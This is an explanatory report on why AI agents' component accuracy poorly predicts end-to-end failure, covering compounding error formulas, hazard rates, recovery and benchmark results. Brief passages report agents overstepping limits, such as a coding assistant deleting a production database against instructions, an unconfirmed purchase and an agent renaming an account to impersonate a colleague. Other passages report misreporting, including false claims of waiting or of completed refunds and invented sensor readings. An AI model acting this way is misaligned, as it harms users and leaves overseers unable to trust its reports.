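# Reliability of AI agents: component accuracy and end-to-end failure rates

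## What is an AI agent made of, and what counts as a failure?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, builds the model's input, runs the tools, records the work and controls when the agent stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort email and handle medical paperwork. An agent is reliable if it regularly achieves the required result on whole tasks. The end-to-end failure rate is the share of attempts that fail to achieve that result.

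Developers also test an agent's parts one at a time, and the parts often score well even when the whole agent does not. The central question about agent reliability is why the accuracy of the parts predicts the agent's failure rate so poorly, and how the harness, the tools and the checks on the agent's work each change that rate.

### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She will choose whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

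The agent works through this task in a loop. The harness sends the model the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model proposes an action, such as calling a tool that looks up the order. The harness runs the call and adds the returned record to the model's next input. The model now has the prices, and it can propose another lookup or a message asking the customer whether she wants the return, which would save her $54.04, or the exchange, which would save her $41.64. After she answers, the model proposes the return, giving the order number, the item number and her credit card. The harness runs that call, which changes the shop's database, and the model writes a closing message. When the conversation ends, a grading program compares the database with the one correct final state and looks for both amounts in the agent's messages.

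Outside a test there is no such answer key, so a business relies on monitors, the fifth and last layer. Monitors are checks by software, another model or a person that can flag, correct or stop the agent's work.

| Layer | What it controls | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What to propose next | Proposes returning the bottle |
| Harness | What the model receives, which proposals run, what carries over between steps, when to stop | Supplies the order record, then runs the return |
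| Tools | What an action can do and which inputs it rejects | Reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile |
| Monitors | What gets flagged, corrected or blocked | Hold a large refund until a person approves it |
| Environment | The facts of the case and the lasting effects | The order database and the customer |

The model and the harness are hard to tell apart in a chat window, but Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that proposing an action is different from executing it. The model can write "I have refunded your bottle", but the refund happens only if the harness runs the call and the tool accepts it. Guo and colleagues count verification among the harness's jobs, though a person or a second model can also do it from outside. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, place both the environment and the criteria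 for success outside the harness.

Whether a model's mistake takes effect depends on which layer enforces the rule it breaks. In the simulated shop, the tools reject an unknown payment method even if the model proposes one. But the rule that a customer must confirm a return before it is processed is written only in the policy, so if the model overlooks it, the return goes through anyway.

### Three things people call a component

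A report that a component of an agent is 95% accurate may refer to a module, a single step or a subtask. A module is a self-contained part, such as a trained classifier or a retriever (a search program that fetches documents for the model). A step is one move in the loop, usually one tool call. A subtask, or skill, is a stretch of work with its own purpose, such as identifying the customer.

In this invented example, a shop tests its refund agent on 100 requests. The retriever fetches the right policy page for 96 of them. The agent makes 600 tool calls, and 588 (98%) use the right tool with the right arguments. Each request has four subtasks (identify the customer, find the order, apply the policy, issue the refund), and the agent gets 372 of the 400 right (93%). Of the 100 requests, 78 end with the correct outcome for the customer. All four figures describe the same test, and a vendor could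 use any of them to advertise the agent.

Even a single step can be judged correct in several ways. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives separate formulas for how often an agent chooses the correct tool, fills in arguments that are valid in form and correct in meaning, and makes calls that run without an error. Each formula pools the steps of every task into one fraction, so an agent could score 95% while making a mistake in every task, if each task took twenty calls and exactly one was wrong.

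The loosest of these measures can come close to 100% even when an agent fails most of its tasks. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model configurations 206 office tasks involving mail, calendars and contacts. The best configuration, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 tool calls. Of these, 99.7% ran without a visible failure of the programming interface (API), but the agent passed only 33.5% of the tasks. A call can run without error and still fetch the wrong message, so the 99.7% measures how well the interface worked more than the agent's judgement. Some tasks also needed tools or mailboxes that the set-up did not supply, but excluding them did not raise the pass rate, which was 28.3% on the remaining 152 tasks.

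Subtask success is a stricter measure, since a subtask has to achieve something. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test on healthcare administration, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in its best-supported set-up completed 89.7% of subtasks and 51.9% of whole tasks. Modules in an agent that searches documents depend on each other through the documents retrieved. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested banking-support agents that must find their rules among roughly 700 interlinked documents, and the best succeeded on about 25.5% of tasks. The agents had trouble both finding the right documents and reasoning about the policies in them, so a better retriever would remove only part of the problem.

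We can estimate the chance that an agent completes a whole task by multiplying the accuracies of its steps, but the estimate depends on some strong assumptions. Before calculating it, we have to define what counts as a failure.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of how far one can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error.

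Suppose the shop has extended its return period from 30 days to 60 but left the old page among its policy documents. The old page is a fault, and it stays dormant until the retriever fetches it. The model's input then contains the wrong period, which is an error. If the agent then refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one, the service has failed. But the retriever may have fetched the new page as well, and the model may follow that one. Or the customer may be asking after ten days, when both periods give the same answer. In these cases the error causes no failure, and Avižienis and colleagues note that this is true of many errors.

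Their scheme also explains why a component's failure is not the same as a system failure. Each component is a system with its own service to deliver. A retriever that returns the wrong page has failed, but the agent using it so far has only an error.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They point out that a malformed tool call can be an error that the agent recovers from, whereas an unauthorised disclosure of data is a failure even if the final answer is good. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks on a business-software platform, because the agents generally recovered from individual failed calls.

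Papers define "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), for instance, follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is its manifestation in the software, so the error comes before the fault.

### How an attempt can fail

The plainest failure is a wrong result, such as when the refund goes to the wrong card or the amount is off. An attempt can also stop abnormally, meaning that it crashes, runs out of time or leaves nothing usable. Zhang and colleagues measured the two separately over 52,168 recorded attempts. They found that some attempts ended normally with the task unsolved, and some that stopped abnormally still earned credit for their work.

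An agent can also cause a harmful side effect, a change that nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The account kept the new name. Worse side effects have occurred in real deployments. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

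A silent failure is a wrong result delivered as if it were right. For example, an agent might tell a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't, and the customer finds out from a bank statement. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure, and use "silent" for a system that delivers no output at all.) The harness can also produce silent failures on its own. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed attempts by one multi-agent system. In 26 of them (45% of the failures, not of all attempts), the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge, and the harness then issued an ordinary-looking final answer that no agent had written.

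### One attempt, two verdicts

Whether an attempt counts as a failure can depend on what is checked. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks, with separate checks on the agent's replies, its actions, their order and the final records. In one attempt, the agent put through a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply passed, and it had taken the required actions in the right order. It failed only the check on the records, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, 650 attempts passed the check on replies but failed at least one other check. When every check was required, success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%, so the best system failed about one task in six.

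An agent can also fail while leaving the database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could earn full marks in their shop after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rechecked attempts that had earned full marks against stricter requirements. The agent also had to follow the policy, state it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions. In one attempt, the agent changed a flight booking correctly but told the passenger that a connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the original successes broke at least one requirement. For GPT-5 in the shop, applying the stricter requirements to the same attempts lowered the success rate from 79%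 to 58%, which doubled the failure rate from 21% to 42%.

GPT-5 itself made those stricter judgements. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs in which it had found violations, and agreed with it in about 94% of cases. This supports its findings but doesn't show how many violations it missed. Their rule also gives misquoting a policy the same weight as making a forbidden cancellation, so a business that cares far more about forbidden cancellations would want to count failures differently.

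Strict tests can also fail good work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a booking task in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The attempt failed the test as written, though the customer got a better solution. The guide also sketches a refund test that checks the customer's identity, the size of the refund, the closing of the ticket and the tone of the replies, and allows at most ten turns. If every check must pass, an agent that does everything else correctly but takes eleven turns fails the test.

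### Doing it once and doing it every time

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and reliability is whether it does it every time. The two differ because language models give varying outputs, so the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Under the shop's original grading, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 92% of the tasks at least once in four attempts (a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) and 58% of them all four times (pass^k). The 92% is useful to someone who can choose among four drafts of a computer program, but a customer claiming a refund gets only one attempt.

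Newer systems still vary from run to run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored highest in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, passed an average of 85.53% of tasks over three rounds but only 78.20% in all three. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks switched between pass and fail.

An average success rate also doesn't show which requests an agent fails on. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be reliable within its limits. For example, two refund agents could each succeed 80% of the time. One always fails on exchanges, which make up a fifth of the requests, and handles everything else correctly. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any request. The shop can send exchanges to its staff and let the first agent do the rest, but it would have to check every refund the second agent handles.

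## If each step rarely fails, how often does the whole task fail?

If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, its estimated chance of getting every step right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would therefore fail about 64% of such tasks. Researchers often explain agents' failures this way. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that even a small error rate per step compounds until agents that are reliable on short tasks fail at nearly all long ones.

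### Multiplying the steps

The chance that an agent gets two steps right is the chance that it gets step 1 right, multiplied by the chance that it gets step 2 right after getting step 1 right. Extending this to N steps gives a product of N numbers, and that product is always correct. But a test of single steps doesn't supply those numbers, because each one describes a step taken after a particular history. The independence assumption fills the gap. If a failure in one step doesn't change the chance of failure in another, the history makes no difference, and each number is simply the accuracy of that step. If every step also has the same accuracy p, then

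chance that all N steps are right = p^N

This equals the agent's success rate only if every step is necessary and the agent never repairs a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task an agent can handle. If H is the number of steps at which success falls to a required rate s, then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives

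H = ln s / ln p

The table shows H, in steps, for several accuracies and required success rates.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from this. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long. They took their assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was less hopeful: one of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes its output one piece at a time.)

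Reliability engineers use the same formula for a series system, a machine that works only if all its components work. A machine has a fixed number of components, but the number of steps in a task depends partly on the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Setting N to 80 would then treat the task's length as the cause of the failures that lengthened it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* avoids this by defining a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, such as eight for finding and buying headphones on a website.

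The prediction also depends on what we count as a component. In the previous section's invented test, the refund agent made six tool calls per request with 98% accuracy, so the formula predicts 0.98^6, or 89% success. The agent also completed four subtasks per request with 93% accuracy, which predicts 0.93^4, or 75%. Its actual success rate was 78%.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoided the problem of counting steps by using time instead. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses data from the research organisation METR, which tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each one takes a person. METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which the agent succeeds half the time.

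Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this chance is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with the length of the task, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / half-life)

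This is p^N with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent that must succeed 80% of the time can take on tasks up to about a third as long as its half-life, and one that must succeed 99% of the time is limited to about one seventieth.

The constant-hazard model roughly fitted METR's data. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Other agents' 80% horizons were also shorter than the model predicts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three times or so.

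In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's fit gave a k below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans.

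The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives one of 3 seconds. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain.

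### A direct test

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a company that makes API testing software, built the long tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* out of short ones. They could therefore check directly whether multiplying the short tasks' success rates gives the success rate of the long ones.

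A generator program produced 13 simulated "worlds", each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data download has stopped working because a login token has expired. The agent has to get a new token from the location given in the error message, fetch the current reading, and report it with its reference number. Each subtask started from the state left by a successful attempt at the previous one. A subtask entered the test only if a weaker model could solve it at least three times in ten.

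Wan and colleagues ran 19 models in the same harness, on single subtasks and on chains of them, with five attempts at each. To pass, an agent had to leave the simulated services in the right state and give a final answer that was correct in every field.

The agents passed 92.9% of attempts at single subtasks. Eleven worlds had a full chain of 20 subtasks, but no model ever passed the chain in two of them. The instructions for those two chains omitted some steps that the grader checked, so Wan and colleagues report results with and without those chains. For the other nine, which they call clean, they multiplied the pass rates of the single subtasks, separately for each model and world. This gave a predicted pass rate of 41.4%, but the agents passed 74.4% of attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which gives a predicted pass rate of 0.949^20, or 35%, for a full chain. It actually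 passed 72.7% of its attempts across all eleven chains and 88.9% on the clean ones.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. One is that chains are graded selectively. The grader checks only the last subtask and the few earlier ones that later work depends on. An agent can skip much of the rest and still pass, and successful attempts on clean 20-subtask chains made a median of only 14 tool calls. A predicted success rate of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% for each. If a chain tested only seven subtasks, independent failures would give 73% success, which is almost what the agents achieved. Selective grading could therefore account for nearly the whole gap, which weakens the result considerably.

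The other explanation is that an agent that handles the early subtasks in a world tends to handle the later ones too. This may well be true, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the grading. A version that graded all 20 subtasks in every chain could separate them.

Agents failed 219 of 855 attempts on the clean chains, and the failures were very unevenly spread. In 169 of them, the agent did the work correctly and failed only on the final answer, for instance by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. All but two of those 169 came from two worlds, where agents passed 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. These figures imply that agents passed about 92% of attempts at the other seven chains, roughly the same as for single subtasks. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly increases the chance of meeting the one part that breaks the attempt.

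### When failures bunch together

Even under strict grading, an agent's success rate can be far above p^N if its errors are concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose a shop's agent needs 20 steps for each customer. For 80% of customers, the records are in order and the agent never makes an error. For the other 20%, the records are disorganized and the agent gets each step right only 75% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%, so p^N gives a success rate of 36%. But the agent succeeds with all of the first group and almost none of the second, since 0.75^20 is 0.3%, so its actual success rate is about 80%.

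For a given average accuracy, any tendency of two steps to fail together raises the chance that both succeed. When each step fails 5% of the time, both succeed 90.25% of the time if the failures are independent and 95% of the time if the steps always fail together.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite result, that positively correlated errors push success below p^N. The derivation starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of errors vary more between attempts. But the extra variation includes more attempts with no errors as well as more with many, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

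When the steps of a single task differ in accuracy, calculating from their average overestimates the task's success rate. If 19 steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average accuracy is 97.5%. Raising this average to the 20th power gives 60%, but the true success rate is 50%. Multiplying the separate accuracies, as Wan and colleagues did for their pooled figures, avoids this error.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks may also explain Ord's falling hazard rate. If every task has a constant hazard but some are harder per minute than others, agents will rarely finish the long, hard ones. Their successes on long tasks then come mostly from easy ones, and the overall curve flattens as if the hazard were falling. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no such curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard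 that stays constant or even rises within each task, so the curves don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks provide more information because they show how much the tasks differ. Zhao used METR's repeated attempts and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For several leading models, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. But the estimates can be interpreted this way only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments show that they are not always.

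### When a long task makes its steps harder

Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Every 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step problem. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

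A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the same 48 steps when they were the first half of a 96-step problem. These models used no tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But the experiments show that accuracy measured on short tasks can overestimate accuracy on the same steps in a long task, which makes p^N too high as well.

An agent's mistakes can also make its later steps harder, because the harness usually includes the agent's earlier outputs in its next input. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn, and the model added that word's number to the total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within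 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the model was less accurate than on turn 1, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but inserted errors made them less accurate too.

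This result did not hold for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, which did not get worse even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. An agent can't always ignore its earlier output, because it may need an order number that it looked up ten steps ago. Removing older turns from the input helped the models that don't reason, but this works only if the task doesn't need those turns. Taking a majority vote at each turn helped only a little.

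Records of agents at work show a similar pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled each step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

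These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. In the example of the shop with messy records, a step is wrong 4% of the time after a correct step and 25% of the time after a wrong one, although no step affects any other. The error rate is higher after a wrong step because the agent is then more likely to be dealing with a difficult customer. Comparing attempts by the same model at the same task removes much of this problem. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Wilson Lee that made this comparison for agents using tools. When one call departed from the usual path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so too.

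An agent can make many errors and still complete a task, provided it notices and corrects them. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B does this on two tests of tool use, with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identifying the errors and recoveries. About 19.5% of the agent's steps were wrong, and it later recovered from 18.7% of those. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the attempts that contained any, but in only 3.4% of such attempts on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test from the previous section.

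Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the figures depend on GPT-5.6 Terra's judgement, so they are probably a poor guide to the best current agents. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake. Agents do recover well from some errors, such as the failed tool calls in the previous section's business-software tests. A failed call usually returns an error message, while a call that fetches the wrong customer's record may look normal.

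### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues describe a simple model that accounts for both errors and recovery. At each step, a run is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error that could still be repaired, or failed if the damage is permanent. In the earlier example of the outdated policy page, reading the page contaminates the run. The run becomes clean again if the agent finds the current page and corrects its plan, and it fails if the agent wrongly refuses the refund.

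Three numbers control the movement between states:

- q is the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step.
- r is the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean again.
- b is the chance that a contaminated run fails.

A contaminated run stays contaminated with probability 1 − r − b, and a failed run stays failed. For illustration, Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5%, values they did not measure. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are clean. If r is 25%, about 64% have not failed, and most of those are clean.

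This is because a contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails first is b / (r + b). With r = 0, every error eventually causes the run to fail. With r = 25%, the chance is 0.05 / 0.30, or one in six. To do as well without recovery, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% per step to just under 0.6%.

Small amounts of recovery help much less. If the agent repaired 18.7% of its errors, as Qwen3-8B did in Li and Cai's tests, r would be only about 1.2%, and about 17% of runs would avoid failure over 100 steps.

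In this model, a run must become contaminated before it can fail, so a clean run can't fail in a single step. A test that started every step from a clean state and counted only permanent failures would therefore find no failures, and p^N would predict 100% success on tasks of any length. If the test counted every error instead, p would be 97%, and p^N would predict 5% success over 100 steps. The actual success rate is 64% when r = 25%. Neither test can predict how often the whole task fails, because they don't measure recovery.

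The model is still too simple in some ways, because it treats all tasks as equally difficult and gives an agent the same chance of noticing an error after fifty steps as after one. An old error may be harder to repair, because more of the agent's later work depends on it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no response completely removed the error.

### What the formula is good for

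The formula is useful for rough planning. The table shows that a process with 100 necessary steps and no way to repair mistakes needs about 99.9% accuracy per step to succeed 90% of the time, and that 99% is not nearly enough. A developer who can't reach 99.9% has to shorten the process or add a way to catch and repair errors.

The p^N estimate also gives researchers a baseline to compare with real results. If agents succeed more often than p^N, the errors may be concentrated in a few cases, the agents may be correcting them, or the grading may be lenient. If they succeed less often, the steps probably become harder within the longer task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete long tasks.

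But a component's accuracy isn't enough to calculate the whole agent's failure rate with p^N. Without the independence assumption, an average accuracy of 95% over 20 necessary steps is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95%. The agent would succeed 95% of the time if all its errors fell in the same 5% of tasks, and never if it made exactly one error in every task. Only tests on full-length tasks can measure the agent's actual success rate. Zhao suggests that these tests also record whether the agent is still correct at a fixed checkpoint in short and long versions of the same task, to show whether the early steps become harder when more work follows.

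## How can every part be right and the result wrong?

An agent can give a wrong answer even when every tool it calls returns a correct value, because it also has to choose which values to fetch and how to combine them. The formula p^N, which gives a 100% success rate when every component is always right, does not account for these choices.

### Correct readings, wrong answers

Manufacturers assemble lithium-ion batteries using ultrasonic welding, which joins pieces of metal by pressing them together and vibrating them about 20,000 times a second. The welding tool wears down and the metal is sometimes contaminated, but workers can't easily see either problem on the factory floor. Researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors therefore built two classifiers that judge each weld from its sensor signals. One labels the tool as new, worn or damaged, and the other labels the metal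 surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, gave six language models these classifiers as tools and asked them questions about batches of cycles, usually eight at a time. One question asks which cycle shows the most wear, and another asks for the first cycle in a list whose tool is not new. A short script could answer all the questions exactly, and the grading program computes its answer key by applying simple rules to the output of the same classifiers. If a classifier mistakes a worn tool for a new one, the key contains the same mistake, so the agent loses no marks for it. Every recorded error therefore comes from orchestration, the researchers' term for choosing the tool calls and combining their results.

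The researchers asked six batch questions three times each. They also rewrote three of the batch questions, and three questions about single cycles, in nine ways each.

| Model | Single cycle, reworded (81 attempts) | Batch (18 attempts) | Batch, reworded (81 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
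| o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 39% | 54% |

Every model could read a single cycle perfectly, but their success on the original batch questions ranged from 39% to 100%. (All nine of Opus's errors came from one question in which several cycles were almost tied, and the model gave weight to a difference of about three billionths.)

To find the causes, the researchers reran four of the batch questions, recorded every value the tools returned, and replayed all 15 failures in the 72 attempts. In ten failures, the agent never queried the cycle that decided the answer. In four, it had the deciding value but misapplied the rule, much like the APIFlow-Bench agents that did the work and then got the final answer wrong. In the last one, it made invalid tool calls and answered anyway. The tools never returned a value that differed from the answer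 key's.

Most of the failures involved the way the tools handle memory. The agent loads a cycle and then calls other tools, which read whichever cycle it loaded last. When GPT-4.1 had to find the first cycle whose tool was not new, it loaded all eight cycles in a row, and each one replaced the one before. It then classified only the last cycle and answered with the first one on the list, number 12798. The correct answer was the fourth, number 12891. GPT-4.1 did this in all three of its attempts, though it had used only 9 of its 60 permitted tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loaded and classified the cycles one at a time and stopped at the fourth.

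In nine of the 15 failures, the agent made eight loads in a row and then gave the first cycle on the list as its answer. These failures are silent because a technician who receives a plausible cycle number has no reason to doubt it. The invalid calls were easier to spot. They came from o4-mini, which invented sensor readings and passed them to a tool that takes no input. The harness rejected seven of its eight calls with an error message, but o4-mini still named a cycle.

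In October 2026, the researchers changed one setting for GPT-4.1 and kept the tools and questions the same. By default, the model could make several tool calls in one turn, and it answered 25 of 60 batch questions correctly. When they limited it to one call per turn, it answered all 60 correctly. Parallel calls save time, and tools that load one cycle at a time match how the existing monitoring software works. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but GPT-4.1 often failed when the two were combined.

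The study covers one welding process, one set of tools and two model vendors. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are also old models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the newest agents. Ajenifujah and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking of the models' abilities, because the models differ in size and training and the test used only one interface. They haven't yet reported results for an agent that specifies the cycle in every call, so that it doesn't need to keep track of what it loaded last.

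The grading also doesn't count the classifiers' own mistakes. When the researchers tested the classifiers on conditions left out of their training, the one for tool wear was right 92.2% of the time and the one for surfaces only 56.8%. Even an agent that scored 100% would repeat these mistakes, so its failure rate in a factory would be higher than its failure rate in the test.

### Eleven days of passing checks

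Updating one component can also make it incompatible with the others. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system in which a retriever fetched documents and a language model used them to answer questions. The quality of the answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing content. Nobody noticed for 11 days because every health check passed.

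The retriever turned each document and question into a vector (a list of numbers) and fetched the documents whose vectors were most similar to the question's. A rebuild of the document index changed how the system normalized, or scaled, the vectors, which shifted the similarity scores. After that, 40% of the documents the retriever returned were irrelevant, but the language model still wrote fluent answers from them.

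The explanation has a gap. Paul and Nandy describe the similarity measure as cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so scaling alone would not have changed the scores. A related measure, the dot product, does depend on length. Suppose a relevant document scores 0.9 and an irrelevant one 0.5 when both vectors have length 1. If a rebuild doubles the length of the irrelevant document's vector, its score doubles to 1.0 and it moves to first place. The actual error may have arisen in a similar way.

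The passing checks measured speed, error rates and uptime, but not whether the documents were relevant. The retriever itself had failed, and rerunning its accuracy test after the rebuild would have revealed the problem.

Another incident in the paper is a clearer case of parts that work separately but not together. A scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a newer embedding model (the program that produces the vectors), while the system kept using the old one for questions. Either model would have worked if the system had used it for both documents and questions. But vectors from different models are not comparable, and the average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the problem lasted nine days, until a user complained.

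Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents from open-source projects and companies. In 51% of them, the system produced wrong output while passing its health checks. Such failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. These figures are rough, since the company reports came from only a few organisations. At least one explanation is also doubtful, because Paul and Nandy attribute an incident to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which computers normally store as the same number.

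### Good at the parts, worse at the whole

Current models handle single tool calls well but find whole tasks harder. In *System 1 agents* (2026), the best language-model agent chose the right tool for 95.1% of requests, filled in the arguments correctly for 97.2%, and got everything right for 91.3%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the test of customer-management work, the sixteen systems completed an average of 56.35% of the customer-support tasks, the hardest kind, and 90.24% of the onboarding tasks.

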